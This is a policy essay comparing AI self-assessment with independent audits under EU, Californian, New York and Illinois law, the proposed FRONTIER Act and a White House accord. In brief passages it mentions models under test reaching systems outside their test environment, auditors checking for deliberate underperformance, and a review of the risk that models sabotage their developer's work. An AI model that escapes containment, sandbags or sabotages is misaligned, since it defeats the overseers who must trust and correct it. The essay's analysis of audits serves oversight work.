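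The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were late. As a result, no provider has yet had to sign one of these declarations, and there is no record of whether providers sign them honestly. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

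### What California and New York require

Two American state laws rely on frontier developers' own accounts of their safety work. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the computing threshold for New York. According to the law firm Davis Polk, these companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California.

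The final version of neither California's nor New York's law requires an independent audit, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the New York Act's requirements, but it describes the law before the final amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would change it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weakening of the New York text to pressure from the technology industry. California requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators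 took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none did.

These laws leave more to the developer than the EU Act does. A European provider judges its own product against requirements that the legislature wrote. A frontier developer in California or New York also writes much of the framework it will be judged by, so a company with a modest framework can follow it faithfully and have few failures to report.

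### Who would discover a false declaration

Supporters of self-assessment rely on more than developers' goodwill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that legal and reputational risks give companies strong incentives to avoid harm. California's law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. However, penalties deter a company from making false statements only if it expects someone to discover them, so the argument depends on who is able to do that.

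Customers can find some errors. A doctor who compares a summary with the patient's record will notice a missing allergy. Bias in hiring software is harder for a buyer to notice, because each ranking may look reasonable even if the software systematically marks down older applicants. A rejected applicant sees only one decision. Detecting the bias would require comparing results across many applicants, and the provider and the employer, who have the data, have little reason to publish an unfavourable answer.

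Regulators can demand information that customers cannot see. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of certain products, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, appoint independent auditors to help and order a company to provide access to its AI system. If the product breaks the rules, the office can fine the company, publish the decision with the company's name and order the company to correct the product. A company that resists an inspection may face penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. National authorities supervise most other products, including hiring software from a company that builds on someone else's model.

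These are formidable powers, but the office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a formal investigation. It can request information earlier, on its own initiative or after a complaint. If no one complains and the office doesn't ask about a product, a false declaration about it can stand for years. Random inspections would help more than larger fines, because every provider would know that someone might read its file.

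Some supporters of light regulation have also tried to limit what regulators learn. US state insurance regulators have been drafting a tool to collect information about insurers' AI systems. BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association asked them to narrow their requests and respect insurers' confidentiality agreements with AI vendors. According to Mondaq's *Blue Cross advocates for less regulation of AI by states*, the association wanted insurers to be allowed to omit the vendor's name. Without the name, a regulator that found a fault at one insurer could not tell which others were using the same product. Insurers may have contracts to honour, but an industry that proposes enforcement instead of audits weakens its case by restricting the information regulators need to enforce the rules.

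Employees are often the only people who know that a published account is false. California's law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but MultiState notes that New York's final Act does not. New York has therefore given up both the auditor and some of the protection for employees who might have done part of the auditor's job.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts New York's maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment, the maximum for a first violation was $10 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. If its executives thought there was a one in ten chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $100,000, which is less than the Chamber's estimate for an audit.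 Losing customers could cost far more, but customers also leave only after someone discovers the problem.

Penalties for lying do even less to deter honest mistakes. A vendor that never tested its assistant on scanned pages can truthfully write that it knows of no failures there. California's ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A rule that punishes only false statements can even reward a company for not testing. The EU Act is better designed in this respect because it makes the provider responsible for the product's compliance with the requirements as well as for the contents of the declaration.

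### Why self-declaration works for a kettle

Self-declaration works for many ordinary products. Manufacturers can sell electric kettles in the EU based on their own assessments, and few people worry about this. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust frontier companies "checking their own homework", given the record in other industries, but the example of kettles shows that this record is not uniformly bad.

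The kettle maker's declaration is credible because many people could easily prove it wrong, which puts pressure on the maker to be honest. Published standards set the tests and the pass marks. An inspector, a consumer magazine or a competitor can buy the same kettle in a shop and repeat those tests without the maker's permission. The kettle on sale in June is the same as the one the maker tested in March. If it gives someone a shock, the victim notices at once and knows who made it, and the authorities can take the model off the shelves.

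A narrow AI product can come close to this. A hospital could write a limit on how often the product misses allergies into its contract, require the vendor to announce every version change, and keep the right to rerun the vendor's tests on its own records. The hospital could then check the vendor's self-assessment within weeks, which might be a sensible substitute for an audit if the vendor is small. The hiring software doesn't come as close, because its worst errors show up only in data that few people hold.

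Customers are least able to check developers' claims about frontier models where the stakes are highest. When a developer states that its safeguards would stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, ordinary customers cannot safely test the claim and would not come across a failure in normal use. The first public evidence against the claim could be an attack.

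## The case for requiring an independent audit

An independent auditor could check a frontier developer's claim about biological weapons without making anything dangerous public. The developer would show the auditor its unpublished test results, let the auditor try to get past the safeguards, and explain who approved the model's release. Outsiders would read the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for audits of this kind. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a non-profit set up to promote such audits. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that test frontier models and that developers could hire as auditors, including METR and Apollo Research, so these co-authors have an interest in whether audits are required.

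### Why publication is not enough

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 95 per cent of the company's tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Readers can't interpret that figure without knowing how hard the tests were and whether the testers had switched the safeguards off, but publishing the tests might help someone build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to keep many important facts about frontier models confidential, and that it takes an expert to interpret those facts. They expect the problem to grow, partly because companies may use some dangerous models only internally, where no customer can try them.

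Outsiders already assess frontier models, but developers control much of the work. The testers usually sign confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, and the developer can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the testers publish. Most testers get no more access than an ordinary customer. Some developers mention outside testers without naming them. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether a good result means that the model is safe or that the contract limited what the testers could examine.

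A company's own staff have access that outsiders lack, but a close-knit team can stop questioning its assumptions, and a safety team can come under pressure to approve a model in time for its launch. Outside scrutiny can improve a product before release, as when government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. The developers had agreed to this testing, so these cases are weaker evidence about companies that don't want outside testing.

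If audits were voluntary, a careful developer would also pay for scrutiny while a careless competitor made the same claims for less. Pressure from business customers can correct this, but not for every developer, because some frontier developers sell little or nothing to businesses. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every frontier developer to undergo audits. They recommend that governments require audits when buying AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. They also discuss a general legal requirement but do not settle on a design for it.

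Some advocates of mandatory audits would have private organisations do most of the auditing, under public supervision. Governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and a government that both regulated AI and did all the audits would hold a lot of power over the industry. Public bodies would still set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

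A correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. A company may have a well-guarded public model and a riskier one that only its staff or a particular customer can use. The public model can itself become riskier when the company connects a new tool or relaxes a filter, without any change to the underlying model. Parts that seem safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may contribute to the same harm inside software that chains many small steps. Even the best protections on a public product are useless if a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs the model without those protections.

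The auditor would examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware matters because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. If a company cannot account for how it used its machines, it may have trained an undisclosed model, or it may keep poor records. Governance includes who can delay a release and whether staff follow the written procedure when a deadline is close.

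The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. This scope is wider than that of the American state laws, which focus on catastrophic risks. The audits would not cover broader effects such as changes in the economy, which no auditor could trace to one company's conduct.

### Four levels of assurance

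Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor would state the level in the report so that readers know how far to rely on the conclusion. The proposal's cost estimates are very rough, and its dates for the two highest levels depend on heavy investment starting soon after the proposal appeared in January 2026.

| Level | Usual length | Estimated cost | When feasible |
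|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

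At AAL-1, a small team examines one system. The auditors can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch its safety filters on and off. They run their own private tests, read an overview of the safeguards and interview a few key staff. On the biological weapons claim, they might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the model could reliably help. They would catch obvious failures, but they would rely on the company's account of how it trained the model, and they could miss an ability that takes skill to draw out.

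AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they look at the company's wider practices as well as one or more systems. They see some of the model's internal workings, samples of the training and testing logs, and records of how the company used its computing power. They repeat some of the company's tests, confirm that they are examining the same model customers use, and look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. They also compare what staff tell them with release checklists and decision records. They could then report that they had reproduced the company's results and that the company had followed its release procedure. They would still assume that the areas they sampled were typical and that the company was not actively deceiving them.

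An audit at AAL-3 covers everything the company does. The auditors have full access to every model, may examine any decision, and monitor changes continuously. A detailed account of computing use lets them report that the company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size. They trust that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-4 is for when the company might be trying hard to cheat. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take samples of hardware apart to look for tampering, and use logs in which any alteration can be detected. Its intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The auditors could confirm that the company had kept to agreed restrictions even if it had tried to evade them, but they could not rule out an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

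Brundage and colleagues recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet. As an early example of AAL-1, they cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude models might sabotage the company's work.

These recommendations partly conflict with the case for auditing, much of which depends on distrust of what companies write about themselves. AAL-1 auditors accept most of the company's statements, and AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not lying. The paper acknowledges that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. For now, audits could catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they would probably miss lies by a company determined to deceive them. Such audits are still worth having, and they are cheap for companies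 of this size. The upper estimate for AAL-1 is 0.12 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year.

### What an auditor does with an ordinary product

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) set out a method that an auditor could use on something like the hospital assistant. They prefer the word "assurance" because they see an audit as a check for faults after release, and they want outsiders to help improve a system throughout its development. They define a third party loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company might qualify.

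The assessor starts with a responsibility matrix, a grid that shows who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. The grid covers managers, designers, developers, the organisation that deploys the system, users and the people the system affects. For the hospital assistant, a clinical manager might decide which wards can use it, and an engineer might review reports of missing doses.

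The assessor then asks each group its own set of interview questions to find out whether people did what the grid expects of them. The engineer might say she reviews every report, while the ward doctors say they don't know how to send one. The assessor also examines the data, the model and the test results.

Next, the assessor rates the system on a maturity matrix, a rubric of good practice for each stage. The rubric covers both how people built the system and how well it turned out. In the example, the vendor might score well for testing before release and badly for monitoring afterwards. The assessor then presents the findings and recommends improvements in a report based on a template from business accounting.

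The researchers tried the method on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that the method is comprehensive, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They concluded that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of the assessment matters.

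This evidence is encouraging but thin. The method's designers also ran both trials, and the interviews recorded experts' opinions of the method rather than results they had obtained with it. Other assessors might rate the same system differently. Kim and colleagues check both process and results because they do not try to show that a good process causes good results.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It applies to companies above the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's law. Each company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first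 qualifies, whichever is later.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an earlier text that matches the signed law on the main audit duties. It gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result.

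The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied and explain any material deviation. It must also assess the internal controls, describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

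The auditor checks, among other things, whether the company has obeyed a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to compare the company's public statements with its internal evidence, which the laws of California and New York don't require anyone to do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An auditor could ask to see those reports and what the company did about them.

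The audit requirement has other limits. The list of required contents does not include testing a model, so an auditor could conceivably rely on documents and interviews alone. State officials receive a redacted report and may not learn exactly what the auditor found. The penalty for failing to get an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since an AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, the fine alone would give a reluctant company little reason to pay for its first one.

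California is preparing for AI auditors before it requires developers to hire them. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills on the subject. SB 813 establishes how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. In 2023 it had favoured voluntary commitments on some matters.

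### Checking a company against its own framework

NetChoice's witness objected that no auditor could judge whether a catastrophic risk was "unreasonable". The engrossed Illinois bill doesn't ban releasing a model that poses such a risk, and the summary of the signed law by Levi and colleagues doesn't mention a ban. The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its published framework, which is much easier to judge, although the company writes the framework itself.

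*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how to put laws of this kind into practice. It describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and verification depends heavily on that decision.

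Almost any conduct would comply with a framework that states that the company will "test models for biological risk and respond appropriately". A better framework might state that the company will not release a model until two teams, working separately, have each spent 100 hours trying to get it to produce usable instructions for making a pathogen, and failed. An auditor could check the dates of the tests against the date of the release. If the tests finished a week after the release, the company would clearly be in breach, whatever the results. The auditor could also read both teams' logs, repeat some of their attempts, and ask the person who approved the release what information she had at the time.

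An auditor could also use incident reports as a check. If the company reported that someone had stolen a model's weights, the auditor could compare each step of its response with the framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs more organisations able to evaluate AI.

Even a thorough audit of this kind shows only that a company kept its promises, however modest. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards and generally require only that companies have policies.

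### The FRONTIER Act

The federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would address this gap for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It sorts developers by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

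| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; register; have an annual independent audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

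The annual audit closely resembles Illinois's and checks whether the company followed its own framework. The licensed verifier must judge whether the framework and the company's risk management are good enough. About five companies would need one, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers. Some in the industry objected to its auditing and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

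To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan of its tests and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The verifier would have a strong reason to report problems, because the Under Secretary could revoke its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

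The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Developers that broke the audit or verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, far more than Illinois can impose.

King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, since the standards would soon be out of date. Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, describes the verifiers' work in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* as "an independent crash test of the products themselves". That comparison is too generous, because crash testers have agreed speeds, barriers and dummies, whereas each verifier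 would propose its own tests.

The bill's standard is also very loose, because it accepts a company's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The smallest financial catastrophe the bill covers is just over $1 billion in damage. A 0.1 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of about $1 million, which the benefits of almost any successful product would exceed. A verifier who considered a pandemic instead could find the same 0.1 per cent chance intolerable. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the Under Secretary's rules would have to narrow the difference.

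The bill has not become law. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would stop states, including Illinois, from imposing their own frontier auditing requirements. Its annual audits would begin a year after enactment, so if it became law in early 2027, they would start at about the same time as the audits planned in Illinois.

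### Whether there are enough auditors

An audit of a frontier developer needs people who understand model testing, information security, biology and corporate governance, and few organisations employ all of them. Brundage and colleagues accept this and suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from other organisations but remain responsible for the whole report. For example, a large accounting firm could work with a small group that tests models. They also propose an accreditation programme and extra training for academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

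Fear of lawsuits could further reduce the supply of auditors. An honest but unfavourable report might lower a developer's share price, and the developer could sue an auditor that has far less money. One proposal is to give legal protection to auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, with limits so that someone remains liable when a missed problem hurts people.

The shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason to start small than to wait. Only a handful of companies would need the most demanding audits, and a requirement gives audit firms a reason to train people. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a licensed verifier would sensibly begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. Under the bill, GAO would also report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence. Illinois has set a fixed date without such a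 safeguard. If few qualified auditors are available in 2028, companies may have to choose between a weak audit and a fine.

### Whether audits would become box-ticking

Even a well-qualified auditor can end up checking that documents exist without asking whether anyone is safer, which Brundage and colleagues treat as one of the main dangers. Companies learn to pass a test once it becomes a target, and official standards take years to change, while models change in months.

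Supporters of required audits propose fixing what an audit should establish and leaving the methods flexible. Auditors would choose their own tests and could widen an investigation if they found something worrying. They would keep their test questions secret, and companies would promise not to train models on them. Auditors could also plant distinctive text among the questions, which would help show later whether a company had broken that promise.

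Flexibility lets a company look for the auditor with the gentlest methods. Under the proposal, a body like the PCAOB would therefore inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. One of its methods would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the first auditor had found nothing wrong and the second found that the company had skipped half its safety tests, the inspectors would have reason to question the first auditor.

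The proposal depends heavily on this body, and no such body exists yet for AI. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary some of the body's powers over licensed verifiers, but the auditors who do the annual compliance audits would not need a licence. The penalties in the engrossed Illinois bill apply to developers, not to auditors who do careless work.

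## The case for self-assessment first and outside verification after

On the staged view, the developer writes down its claims about its product, and an outsider then checks them. NTIA leaned toward this view in 2024 when it found that self-assessments will often be the starting point for independent evaluations. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (NTIA, 2024) adds that the internal assessment could be one of the main things an independent evaluator examines, if the developer makes it available.

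Supporters of mandatory audits also expect developers to submit their own assessments, so the two positions overlap considerably. They differ mostly over products with modest risks. Under the staged approach, every developer assesses its product, but the amount of outside checking depends on what could go wrong. NTIA wants a mix of internal and independent evaluation and thinks independent evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems. This leaves open how much checking other systems need and who should decide that.

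### Why the developer should go first

Suppose the vendor of the hospital assistant writes a ten-page self-assessment that names version 3.2, limits the intended use to discharge letters, lists 14 kinds of error that customers have reported, and describes the test behind each accuracy figure. An outside verifier could ask three hospitals for 30 complaints they had sent the vendor, look for each one in the list, and rerun a few of the tests, which might take her a week. If four complaints are missing, she has learned about four faults and that the vendor's list is unreliable. Without the document, she would have spent the week finding out which version the hospitals were using, and she would have had no claim to disprove.

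Going first also commits the developer to an account of its failures before it knows which ones the verifier will look for, much as the finance manager signs her monthly comparison before the auditor picks a month to check. A developer that could wait for the verifier's findings would be tempted to list only those.

Commenters told NTIA that self-assessments help a company identify risks and build its ability to manage them. An audit of a company that has never examined its own product would probably produce little more than a list of missing documents.

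Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, were much more sceptical. In a paper that NTIA quotes, they argued that systems relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the leading companies, overburden small ones and weaken regulators' ability to enforce the law. They were especially critical of audits by the company itself or its contractors. Their objection is strongest when the outside check never happens because the hospital accepts the vendor's self-assessment for the time being and nobody sets a date for verification.

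As a partial remedy, PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, suggested to NTIA that companies be required to disclose any third-party assurance they had obtained or explain that no AI accountability work had taken place. A hospital could then at least see that nobody had checked the vendor's statement. A rule specifying when an outsider must check would do more, and existing schemes set that point in quite different ways.

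### When an outsider has to step in

The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies decide whether to follow self-assessment with an outside audit. Its STAR for AI scheme is a public register of organisations that provide AI services. For Level 1, a company answers a detailed questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers. For Level 2, it also needs an outside audit. When the scheme launched in 2025, this meant certification under ISO/IEC 42001.

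Publishing the answers is useful in itself, because customers, competitors and former employees can read them and object. But the scheme is voluntary, and a vendor with something to hide can stay at Level 1 for as long as its customers tolerate it. Level 2 also verifies less than a buyer might assume, because an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how the company manages AI as a whole and may never test a particular answer in the questionnaire.

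The US defence department makes the decision itself. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The programme deals with cybersecurity in general, but it is probably the largest working example of the staged approach. The contract specifies which level a company needs:

- At Level 1, for basic contract information, the company checks itself against 15 requirements every year.
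- At Level 2, for more sensitive material such as technical drawings, there are 110 requirements. Some contracts let the company score itself every three years, and others require a certified outside assessor.
- At Level 3, for the most sensitive programmes, the department's own assessors add further checks after an outside assessor has certified the company at Level 2.

The department brought in outside assessors because self-assessment alone had proved unreliable. For years, contractors had been responsible for meeting the 110 requirements with little verification, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they were not doing so consistently. The department kept self-assessment for less sensitive information largely to hold down costs, particularly for small suppliers. In its 2024 rule, it estimated that about 139,000 companies would need only Level 1, about 77,000 would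 need an outside assessor at Level 2, and about 4,000 could assess themselves at Level 2.

At Level 2, a company that scores itself uses the same requirements and scoring method as an outside assessor. It starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met. A senior official affirms every year that the company still complies, and a false affirmation can expose the company to triple damages under the False Claims Act. The department can send its own assessors to a company that has scored itself, and their result overrides the company's. A self-score under these rules is an assertion that someone else can check by repeating the assessment and comparing the scores.

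The programme also phases in outside checks gradually. The first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment. In the second, scheduled to start on 10 November 2026, new contracts begin to require outside assessment at Level 2 where it applies. Full implementation is due in November 2028. This schedule gives assessment firms time to hire, which would help AI auditing as well. The scoring would be harder to copy. An assessor can check whether a company meets each of 110 agreed requirements, such as requiring two forms of identification at login, but no equivalent list exists for a good summary of a patient's record.

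The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives frontier developers some say in whether their models are independently evaluated. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to evaluate their most capable models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to have qualified independent evaluators do so as well. A developer may skip the outside evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with respect to that risk, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

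The exception for similar models is sensible for minor updates. It applies only if the developer has found no materially different way for the model to cause harm and the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities. But the developer makes this comparison itself, so if it overlooks a new danger, the model also skips the outside review that might have caught it.

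A developer that finds no outside evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That is better than ignoring the missing evaluation, but the developer also decides how much uncertainty to allow for. The code requires it to justify the omission in its report to the EU's AI Office, which can at least challenge a weak justification.

### The White House accord

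Six American companies have promised to follow self-assessment with outside verification for frontier models. President Donald Trump and the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes four layers of controls and audits.

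Each company first sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. An internal team then makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems.

Next, an external auditor or evaluator provides, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

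Hacking was already a concern when the companies signed. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment. A company might respond by cutting test models off from the internet and logging every attempt to connect. Its internal team could try to get past the block each week. The external auditor would repeat some of those attempts and compare the logs with the team's reports. If a fault the team found in March was still there in May, the board committee would ask why.

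The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation and largely welcomes the accord, but notes unanswered questions. "Self-regulation" is an accurate term for the enforcement, since no outsider can compel a company to keep its promise. But it understates what the companies promised, which goes beyond the law in California and New York, where no company has to hire an independent auditor.

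The signatories expect more to follow. They agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes their statement that it may make sense to turn the steps into "laws or regulations" over time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

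The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable agreed with the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
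| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. This isn't a serious problem, since auditors need time to plan and can point out vague standards before the companies adopt them. A bigger weakness is that, as Stan notes, the timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish.

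Many Type 2 SOC 2 reports cover six months of controls in operation. If an auditor wanted to observe the controls for that long and the company adopted its standards on 31 January 2027, the evidence would not be complete until the end of July. The board committees will probably have only their own companies' accounts at their first meetings. For at least several months, the accord may rely on self-assessment, even with an auditor under contract.

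### How the accord compares with Sarbanes-Oxley

The accord's four layers closely resemble the structure of financial reporting, but the resemblance is weaker in the details.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the controls | A recognised framework, usually COSO's | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Company's own check | Management publishes an assessment every year | An internal team checks the controls, with no duty to publish |
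| Outside check | At larger companies, the auditor publishes an opinion every year | An auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, with no set frequency or duty to publish |
| Board's role | The audit committee appoints and oversees the auditor | An independent committee receives reports and oversees repairs |
| If the company fails to comply | Regulators can act, and executives can face criminal penalties | No legal penalty under the accord |

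The accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026) complains about this in *Schellman CEO*, though she runs a firm that sells AI assurance.

On the staged view, the accord's most serious omission is that none of its four layers requires a company to publish an assessment of its own controls. A financial auditor can contradict management publicly because management has already stated publicly that its controls work. Under the accord, the internal team could tell the board in January that everything works, and the auditor could tell the same board in August that it did not, without anyone else learning that they disagreed.

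The companies could easily fix this by each publishing a short signed statement before the audit begins. For example, a company could state that between February and July its controls blocked every attempt by a test model to reach an outside network, except for three listed incidents. The auditor would then publish an opinion on whether the statement was true. Details that might help an attacker could stay confidential.

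The words "operating as intended" create another problem. A company might intend to review one in every 100,000 conversations for signs that someone is seeking help with a biological weapon. If its staff reviewed that many, the control would be operating as intended, even though it would miss nearly all such requests. The accord would be much stronger if the AI auditor, like a financial auditor, also had to assess whether a control would prevent serious errors when people followed it properly.

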